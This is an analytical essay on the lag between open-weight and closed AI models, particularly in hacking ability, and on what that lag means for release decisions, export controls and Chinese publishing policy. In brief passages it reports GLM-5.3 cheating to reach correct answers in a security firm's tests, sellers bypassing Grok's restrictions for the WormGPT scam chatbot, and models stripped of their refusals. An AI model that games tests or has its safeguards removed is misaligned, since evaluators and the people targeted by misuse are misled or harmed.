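On the science questions, there is hardly any gap because every model scores near the top of the scale. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. That test uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and it scores more for building a more powerful exploit.

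Whether Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, caught up with closed models depends on the test. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench.

As Epoch AI points out, an attacker generally needs both to find a flaw and to build an exploit for it. If GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, the weaker skill limits what it can do, so ExploitBench is the better guide to the danger, at least for attackers who can't build exploits themselves. A skilled hacker who mainly needs help finding flaws would get more from the model than its ExploitBench score suggests.

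Epoch AI's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit construction. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it. This was above GPT-5.4 (157), a March model, and just below two April models, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). The closed frontier had by then reached 171. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, translates the same comparison into a lag of six to seven months. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

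The lag of six to seven months is counted back from October, when Epoch AI published its analysis. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3's scores by mid-August, and counting back from then would give roughly four to five months. But only selected security partners could use the model at that point, and for misuse the lag should be measured to the date when people can download the weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that date is in November, a month after Moonshot launched the model.

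A simpler way to measure the lag is to time how long an open model takes to reach a particular capability. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in late September, noted that GLM-5.3 had strong exploit-building abilities like those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. For a capability like this, the date an open model becomes good enough matters more than whether it equals the closed model on an index. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, but that gap does not protect software that GLM-5.3 can break into.

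### Errors in both directions

Cloutier and colleagues describe how a developer can raise its model's score on a public test, without making the model equally better at real work, by building many training exercises that closely resemble the test. All developers have an incentive to do this, but if developers of open models do it more, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

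CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that explanation. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 and about level with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The difference between public and private scores in the 17-benchmark comparison also supports the explanation, though it could have another cause. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies rather than the developer's own service to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup at the hosting company can lower the scores.

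The gap tends to be larger on real work than on benchmarks. Researchers at Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, along with a workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis and fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement. Open models struggled even with the well-defined ones, Mantell and Stewart write. Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. On a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

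Testers can also credit a model with skills it didn't use if they don't notice that it cheated. GLM-5.3 cheated to get some of its correct answers when the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models cheat too, so cheating could make the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

Another reason to think the measured lag is too short is that developers have closed models they haven't yet released. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and they estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If a developer holds its best model back for four months, an open model that seems four months behind is eight months behind what the developer can do. Neither Raschka's figures nor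 Epoch AI's include this delay.

Those months count when comparing the technical abilities of Chinese and American companies, but they don't give hospitals or software companies extra time to prepare unless the developer shares the model or its findings with them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. For most defenders, the useful lag starts when they or someone helping them can first use the closed model.

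Tests can also underestimate open models, mainly because testers seldom get the best out of them. AISI made no special effort to do so and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Small changes can matter, as when GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% without an answer format supplied by Z.ai. Attackers interested in one task can spend weeks adjusting their instructions, the model's weights or their harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts).

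Equal token limits also hide a difference in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 28 cents. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore give the open model more attempts than a test allows. More attempts help only where the model sometimes succeeds, so extra money may do little for a model that stalls at the same step on every run.

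CAISI switched off the closed models' outer filters to measure their full abilities, but it left every model's trained refusals in place, even though users can remove GLM-5.2's. This probably had little effect on CAISI's hacking scores, since GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten exploit-building tasks where CAISI checked for refusals.

Adding all these corrections together would not give the true lag. For general ability, private tests and real work make a lag of at least six months more plausible than one of three or four. Estimates for hacking agree more closely, with AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI all finding lags of four to seven months using different tests. None of these figures covers biology, persuasion or other dangerous abilities, and AISI warned against extending its result to them.

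### Why the lag is not the replacement time

The closed-to-open lag is a reasonable first guess at replacement time for a frontier company deciding whether to publish its best model. Suppose Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026. No open model was close, so people would have had that level of ability earlier, by however long another developer took to release an open model that matched it. According to Fasano and colleagues, a broadly similar open model was available within five months. On Epoch AI's index, matching Mythos Preview took longer, because GLM-5.3 was still slightly weaker in October.

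Even in that case, the figure would be too long if releasing Mythos Preview had helped rivals catch up. They could have studied its design, trained it further or used its answers to train their own models. Without the release, they would have had to work out more for themselves.

When a developer follows others, the lag behind closed models can be almost irrelevant to the harm its release adds. Amazon Ergo scored 323 when its weights came out on 1 December, a level Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had already been available to download for 27 days. By Raschka's measure, Ergo's replacement time was therefore zero, because an equally capable open model already existed. Someone who put 175 days into the formula for added harm would blame Amazon for nearly six months of harm that people could have done with Kimi anyway.

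That conclusion depends on how well the index compares the models, since Ergo could still be easier to run than Kimi or better at a particular dangerous task.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro was a third case. Closed models had been that good for 64 days, but no other open model was. How soon Kimi would be replaced depended on when DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or another developer would publish an open model as good, which can't be estimated from the 64-day lag. On 3 December, 29 days after its release, Kimi was still the leading open model.

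The dates and scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 give some idea of how long such leads last. Each row below starts with the open model that had the highest score at the time and ends with the first open model to beat it.

| Open leader | Weights published | Score | Next open leader | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 58 |
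| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 57 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | 70 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 13 |

A different developer took the lead each time, after an average of 65 days, about half of Epoch AI's four-month lag for the same index. The wait would be shorter if near ties counted. Kimi K2 Thinking came within a quarter of a point of Qwen3-235B after 104 days, and all these scores have margins of error of several points.

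These intervals are still not strictly replacement times, because the table shows only what happened after each developer published. If Moonshot learned something useful from DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 might have come later without it. Developers also watch one another's launches and can bring a release forward or delay it. The average of five intervals from one busy year is a weak basis for a forecast, particularly because four Chinese companies produced every model in the table and their past pace doesn't show whether they will keep publishing.

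### When the frontier moves faster

The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its general index rose by 14 points per year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without such reasoning had improved by six points per year. An open model four months behind would trail by two points at the slower rate and nearly five at the faster one.

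At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to gain the eight points that separated the best closed and open models. This rough figure is much closer to the six months Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 using its stricter rule than to its headline estimate of four months.

The frontier has since sped up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, scored 159 in the May data. The gain of 15 points in less than seven months is equivalent to about 27 points a year, nearly double the earlier rate. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. For example, the score for OpenAI's o3 rose by three points between the October 2025 and May 2026 versions.

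At 27 points a year, a four-month lag equals nine points, more than the whole average gap in early 2026. Open developers could keep the same lag in months and still fall further behind in ability. If a frontier company then published its best model, everyone would get a larger advance over what they could already download. In the formula for added harm, this would raise h even if the replacement time, L, stayed the same.

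The lag barely changed between AISI's July and December analyses, but the best open model went from matching Opus 4.6, a model from February, on short tasks to matching Mythos 5 on networks with stronger security. Companies had about five months' warning of the second model, similar to the first, but they had more to repair in that time.

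## Will an equivalent open model keep arriving?

Expecting a release to matter for only a few months means predicting that another developer will soon publish an equal model. Between May 2025 and April 2026 that prediction would have been right every time, since another developer's model overtook each leading open model within 13 to 129 days. This record doesn't guarantee another quick successor, which depends on companies continuing to train expensive models and give them away, and on their governments allowing it.

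### Cheaper training and willing publishers

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. More organisations can afford to reach that level (the "access effect"), and each organisation can reach a higher level with the same computing budget (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders can therefore stay ahead while the abilities they had a few years ago spread to many others.

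The cost of matching GPT-2 fell nearly 600-fold in about seven years, or around 2.5-fold a year. If the cost of matching a current model fell as fast, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $19 million in three years and $3 million in five. GPT-2 was tiny compared with current models, so the rate may not hold for them. Running an equivalent model gets cheaper too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

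So for any fixed capability, somebody will probably be able to release an open model with it eventually. The forecast also requires somebody to be willing to release one, and to do so within months.

Chinese companies have had good reasons to publish their models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, which kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li says the success of DeepSeek's R1 showed Z.ai's leaders that a company could publish its model, become famous and still attract paying customers. He adds that Z.ai could not enter the American market without doing so, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning a service hosted by a Chinese company.

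Chip shortages are another reason. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese startups struggle to serve many users while also training their next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve the model. The Chinese state helps cover costs through programs such as an $8 billion investment fund, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk.

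### What happened in June 2026

The US Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic on 12 June 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government.

The next day Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. According to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), the company published the weights on 16 June under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. The model's description on Hugging Face, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, advertised "no regional limits".

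Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call GLM-5.2 the market's reply to the order and say it was released under the open licence the next day. The weights actually came out three days later than that. Even so, Z.ai can't have trained a model with 753 billion parameters in four days. At most, the order affected the launch date and the advertising. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* notes that companies rarely launch models on a Saturday and suggests that Z.ai wanted to exploit the mood.

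The episode does support the narrower claim that an order to one American company did nothing to slow a Chinese competitor, which had its own model nearly ready.

But GLM-5.2 was not equivalent to the restricted models. Interconnects compared it with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 204 days earlier. The first open model comparable to Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not arrive until November.

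The restriction had ended months before that. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and by 1 July Graylin and Rosenwasser were describing the ban on Fable 5 as reversed. A restriction that lasted less than three weeks can't show whether a longer one would have failed.

If it had lasted, foreigners would have gone without that level of ability until about November. By early that month, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's founder had come close to predicting this in June, when he told Elon Musk that an open model with Fable's capabilities would arrive before the first quarter of 2027.

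In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on security instead. If open models keep catching up within five months, he is right that restrictions on closed models can't keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors permanently. Restrictions can still delay their access, and five months is long enough to repair a good deal of software.

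### What publishing costs

The cost of matching last year's models is falling, but the cost of building a leading model is rising because developers keep trying to build more capable ones. Z.ai has designed its next model, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as GLM-5.2.

*Open Weight Durability*, a September 2026 essay by an admirer of open models, says its author can "all but guarantee" that these models don't pay for themselves. It attributes their abundance to overinvestment in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's lead, the prestige of publishing, and light regulation. Any of these could change. Developers used to benefit when outside programmers built tools for their models, but most models now work with the same tools, so competitors gain as much from that work as the company that released the model.

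The essay also predicts that a Chinese company would stop publishing its best models if they overtook Claude and GPT. Its example is Meta, which promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped releasing them when it seemed to be ahead.

Companies have been changing their terms. Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to its open Llama models, as a closed model. RedMonk reports that Meta then promised weights for a smaller version, Muse Glimmer, but announced a newer version before delivering them. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model on its own servers. It resumed publishing with Qwen 3.8, using a standard open-source licence for a small model and one that restricts commercial use for the largest. Moonshot also gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than K2. Alibaba and Moonshot now both want a share of the revenue when others host their largest models.

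Alibaba doesn't fit the theory that developers close their models when they lead, since it wasn't leading. Webster attributes the closure to Alibaba's large cloud business, which lets it serve users itself and sell them other things.

A stricter licence won't deter a criminal, who can still download the same file. It matters mainly because it suggests that giving the model away was costing the company money. It might even keep open releases going longer, if licence fees from hosting companies help pay for the next training run.

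Delays in publishing weights matter more to attackers. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more. It also finds that delays seem to be growing. Z.ai took three days with GLM-5.2, and Moonshot took 11 with Kimi K3 and about a month with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is consistent with growing delays, though these are only three releases.

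RedMonk also quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon published Ergo a year later, so an executive's opinion of open models is evidently a poor guide to what the company will do. Amazon rents out the computers on which people run such models, so it can earn money from a model it gives away. Nvidia has a similar motive because it sells the chips, and *Open Weight Durability* names it as a developer that could keep publishing. Startups like Moonshot have no such business and depend on investors and on state support, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns may not continue.

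### Two governments that could interrupt the supply

Chinese developers have relied on American technology by using Nvidia chips smuggled into China, renting others in data centres abroad, and training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). In the last practice, called distillation, a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which saves the developer much of the work of working out how to produce such answers itself.

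In November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to GLM-5.5 to both. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, but the release could now slip to early 2027 or later, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

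Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Parekh also gives a figure of nine months, up from three to six.

These forecasts are new, and the reporting on delays relies on unnamed sources. Similar predictions have failed before. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls produced no lasting gap and encouraged China to build cheaper models and give them away. But those controls left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad and did not address distillation. Chinese-made chips also aren't yet a full substitute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that China has only 5% of America's computing power.

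Even if the forecasts are right, they predict that open models will arrive more slowly, not that they will stop. If every leading open developer took twice as long between releases, the lead would change hands about every 130 days instead of every 65. In the earlier example, where harm halves every six months, the harm that one release adds would rise from 19 units to 34, but the effect would still last only months. The shortage of chips could also encourage publishing, since a company that can't serve its users has more reason to let others run its models.

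The Chinese government could stop these releases. In July its commerce ministry discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including options as strict as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes them as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

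The draft is milder than that title suggests. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology already in the public domain, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports a state-affiliated account's announcement that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't cutting off open models but is making clear that it can.

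Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits on open releases. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed that companies register ordinary open models, submit frontier models to a security assessment, and in principle never publish models that bear on national security. This would still allow hundreds of harmless releases a year, but it would end the few that matter most to whether equivalent open models keep arriving.

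Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would prompt a ban, because China already monitors its internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of biological misuse is more likely to prompt one. He also suggests that officials may feel they can wait, because American companies are about six months ahead and will probably encounter new dangers first. If so, open releases could continue on schedule until a disaster somewhere and then stop within weeks, which no one could have predicted from their past pace.

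### If the releases stop

If the Chinese government had barred further releases of leading models in December 2026, and nobody elsewhere had published anything as strong, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have remained the best model available to people whom Anthropic and OpenAI would ban.

In November, Moonshot might reasonably have estimated that a rival would match Kimi within two or three months. The ban would have extended that lag to years without any change to Kimi.

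The ban would reduce total harm, or at least slow its rise, because criminals would have had Kimi either way and without the ban would soon have had something better. Only the harm that people could trace to Moonshot's decision would grow, because nobody else would have supplied the same capability later.

If China banned open releases, attackers could still use new American open models. Amazon's Ergo was only about three months further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American companies kept releasing open models about that far behind, an equivalent to Kimi would probably take some months longer than usual to arrive, not decades.

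Falling training costs also limit how long it can take for a new open model to match a given level of capability. If costs fell at the GPT-2 rate, a modest company or a university could afford to match Kimi within about five years, and only one of them would have to publish its model. So even if all current publishers stopped releasing open models today, a replacement would probably still arrive within years, unless governments also stopped these smaller publishers.

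### One release can lead to another

The calculation of added harm treats the rival's release date as fixed, but often it isn't. Z.ai decided to publish its models after seeing what R1 had done for DeepSeek, and 17 months after R1 it published GLM-5.2. Other open models had surpassed R1 long before then, but that didn't undo R1's influence on Z.ai.

Developers also build directly on published weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Rio de Janeiro's city government made its own open model from Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national model also uses Qwen. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Cheung and Wang, though most are presumably small alterations that did nothing to advance the frontier. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports in *Two Loops* (2026) that permissive licences and collaboration have sped up work among Chinese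 laboratories, which is a better sign that leading developers depend on published weights.

The campaign against distillation may make open developers depend on one another more. OpenAI can close an account that sends it millions of suspicious questions, but nobody can cut off a developer running Kimi on its own machines. If American models become harder to distil, a strong open model becomes more valuable as a source of training material.

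In the earlier example, a release adds 40 units of harm because a rival would have matched it four months later and defenders can't adapt. The release may also help every later generation of open models arrive one month sooner. If each generation raises the monthly harm by another 10 units, each early arrival adds 10 units to the total. After four later generations, the original release has added 80 units, twice the first estimate, even if nobody has used the model itself for a year.

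The one-month figure is invented, as nobody seems to have measured the real one. The real figure could even be negative, because a rival may abandon an open model if a better one is already free, and a disaster involving one release could lead a government to ban the next. But so far developers have mostly responded to strong open models by publishing more of them, so four months is more likely to understate than overstate how long a release matters.

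### When every developer can say it

In hindsight, Z.ai could truthfully have said that releasing GLM-5.1 made little difference, because Moonshot published a better open model 13 days later. Other developers that recently had the best open model could have said much the same.

Yet between May 2025 and April 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai together raised the best open score on Epoch AI's general index by about eight points. If all four had stopped publishing models after May 2025, the public would have had to rely on whatever OpenAI and a few others chose to release, which would have been a greater loss than a 13-day delay.

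As in the earlier example of four developers releasing a month apart, each company's claim that someone else will publish an equivalent model is true only because the others publish. Z.ai can therefore achieve little by holding back alone. But the claim does not resolve whether the Chinese government should let all four companies publish, because the government could also stop most of the companies that would publish instead.

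The same goes for an agreement between governments. The economics that make open releases fragile also make coordination easier, because as long as a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, an agreement would have to bind only a few developers, most of them in two countries.

### What controls and agreements could change

American export law has been poorly suited to published models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted any model whose weights were already public. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out the perverse result that a developer abroad who trained a model on controlled American hardware could have escaped the restriction by publishing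 the weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it.

RedMonk reports that in July 2026 the White House suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, and that 235 companies soon signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Such a ban would mostly affect people who obey it, because someone planning a ransomware attack could still download a Chinese model such as Kimi.

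Controls are more likely to work before anyone has trained the model, when a government can still withhold something the developer needs. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models if they apply at the right points. Advanced chips and rented computing seem to be two such points, and access to American models' answers is a third, which the companies themselves control. Restricting these could delay the next Kimi by months, but it would not affect the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have.

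Limits on publishing a model also do not stop a government from using it. Anthropic, which competes with developers of open models, has argued that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither limits model releases. A serious agreement would have to set a level of hacking or biological ability above which developers keep their weights private, and provide tests that both sides trust. It would be easy to break, because a single defector or leaked file could make that level of ability public for good.

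An agreement to keep a given capability out of open models would have to bind more developers every year. If costs fell as they did for GPT-2, the group would expand within five years from companies that can spend $300 million on a model to anyone with $3 million. The agreement could therefore hold for some years, but probably not indefinitely. That delay would still be very useful where defenders can't adapt.

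## Do released models fade from use or become more dangerous with age?

A released model can become obsolete because people switch to a better one, or because it stops working against its targets. After people switch, the old model still works until defenders adapt, just as a burglar's old crowbar still opens the same doors until people fit stronger ones. In the formula for added harm, L is the replacement time and d is the rate at which defenders adapt.

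Criminals switch models, as other users do. In *WormGPT*, Kelley (2023) of the security firm SlashNext described a paid chatbot, also called WormGPT, that wrote emails to trick companies into sending money. Its seller had reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model then two years old. Other sellers later reused the name. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) of Cato Networks found that one of them used Mixtral, a newer open model, and another used Grok, a closed model whose restrictions the seller had bypassed.

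GPT-J had become redundant, at least for those sellers, but it hadn't lost any ability. It can still write the emails it wrote in 2023. Whether an accounts department is fooled by one depends on how the department checks payment requests. If Grok's developer closed a seller's account, the seller could go back to an old open model the same day.

### How quickly people switch

Scientists name the models they use in their papers, which leaves a record of use. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them, and counted a model as used only if it helped produce a paper's results. Use of a typical model rose to a peak and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and models released in 2023 after one and a half.

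Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays above half its peak, and finds that lifespans shrink by 23% with each later year of release. At that rate, a model from 2023 lasts about a third as long as one from 2019. Whether the weights were open made little difference. Some of the shrinkage may come from the method, since a model released in 2023 has had no chance to stay popular for five years. But the trend held when Trišović changed the minimum age for including a model, so it is probably real.

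Interest on Hugging Face fades even faster. Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) reported that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew more slowly after several weeks, and suggested that better models were drawing users away. American models may be an exception. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, found that they stay relatively popular long after release.

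Users of a closed model have to switch when its provider shuts it down. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from the major providers. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one of the models used in 34% of those papers. Researchers can run an archived copy of an open model indefinitely, as Trišović notes, and fraudsters can also keep using one long after most people have switched to newer models.

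Download figures are a poor guide to what fraudsters are doing. They count new copies, but someone who saved a model in 2022 never needs to download it again. A gang can also share one copy, or rent access from a hosting company, without adding to the count. Automated software tests inflate the figures by repeatedly downloading the same small models, according to Hugging Face. Users' "likes" don't settle which models are popular either. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked of 2026, according to theCUBE Research.

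Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Even if 99.9% of them came from automated systems, hobbyists and legitimate businesses, the other 410 could have come from people who intend to misuse the model. Download counts wouldn't show whether those people kept using it for years or soon abandoned it.

### Improving a model after its release

People can find ways to do more with a model after its release, even though the published file stays the same. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed methods for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools, writing better instructions, having it produce several answers and choose the best, or training it a little further. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, for most methods, getting the same improvement from the original training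 would have taken more than five times as much computation, and for some more than 20 times. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. The gains were measured on particular benchmarks, and a developer can't simply multiply them together to predict the effect of combining methods.

In January 2025 DeepSeek showed how much one developer can improve another's old model. It trained Meta's six-month-old Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning generated by its own R1 model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the altered model solved 50% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9%. Nobody judging Llama 3.1's risks in July 2024 could have tested for this improvement, because R1 didn't exist yet.

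Z.ai improved its own model in a similar way in 2026. On its page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software, and Z.ai writes that this ability developed faster than it expected.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had GLM-5.2 practise tasks in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces and rewarded it for succeeding. Staff couldn't build enough of these workspaces, so the company had AI agents build them. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but it hadn't aimed for such a large rise in the ability to exploit them.

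GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone with enough money and skill could have attempted the same training, though few people have either. Still, Z.ai's result makes tests like OpenAI's less reassuring. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, its scores barely changed. Z.ai's success shows that one team's failure to improve a model is limited evidence about what another team will manage, especially a year later, when agents can build the exercises. It doesn't show that Wallace and colleagues did anything wrong, since they started from a different model and used different methods.

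Post-training has limits. GLM-5.3 was near the top in coding but scored 34% for accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, well below other leading models. A model also needs some ability to build on, so no amount of further training is likely to turn GPT-2 into a competent hacker.

Outsiders can also get more from a model without changing its weights, by improving the harness or letting the model work for longer. When Z.ai tested Kimi K3 on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, the model completed 36 with a two-hour limit and 70 with a six-hour limit.

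Longer runs cost more, but computing is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a six-hour run a year from now would cost less than a two-hour run does today. But part of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work more efficiently, so someone who stays with an old model would save less.

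The same caution applies to Epoch AI's August 2025 finding about consumer hardware. Models that fit on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers tune small models to the benchmarks more often than large ones. But these were new, small models, and the large models they matched still needed a server. The finding therefore shows how quickly a capability spreads, but not that any particular old model became easier to run.

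Compression can reduce the hardware needed to run a released model. It stores each weight with less precision, which shrinks the file but usually makes the model somewhat less capable. Hugging Face (2026) reported in July that a company called Prism ML had shrunk a model with 27 billion weights from 54 gigabytes to 3.9 while keeping about 90% of its performance. If the method worked as well on Llama 3.1 405B, it would cut the file from 810 gigabytes to about 57. Two gaming cards costing under $5,000 could just about hold that, compared with the $200,000 or more that Solaiman and colleagues estimated for the chips in 2025. However, the method was tested on one model and may not work as well on another 15 times the size.

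People then publish the versions they make, so anyone can download and use them, as with models stripped of their refusals. By early September 2026, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and three that outsiders had trained further. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives by the summer and were gaining about 200 a day, according to Constellation Research. By late November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn survey.

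A released model becomes more dangerous with age if such improvements outpace defences. Suppose the improvements double the harm people can do with the model every year, and would do the same for a rival's equal model. If harm starts at the earlier figure of 10 units a month and defenders cannot adapt, a release four months ahead of its rival adds 45 units, compared with 40 without the improvements. A two-year lead adds 519 units instead of 240. If adaptation alone would halve the harm every six months, the four-month lead adds 36 units instead of 32, and the two-year lead adds 130 instead of 81. Later improvements therefore matter most when no rival will match the model soon.

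### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI feared in 2019 that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, spam and impersonation. When propagandists took up language models, many chose better ones. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) described five campaigns that used its own hosted services, even though OpenAI could monitor them and close their accounts. GPT-2's writing was also fairly easy to recognise. A detector that OpenAI built in 2019 caught about 95% of the text from the largest version.

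People still download GPT-2 millions of times in some months. It is small, free and familiar, so programmers use it for teaching and for checking that their software works. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

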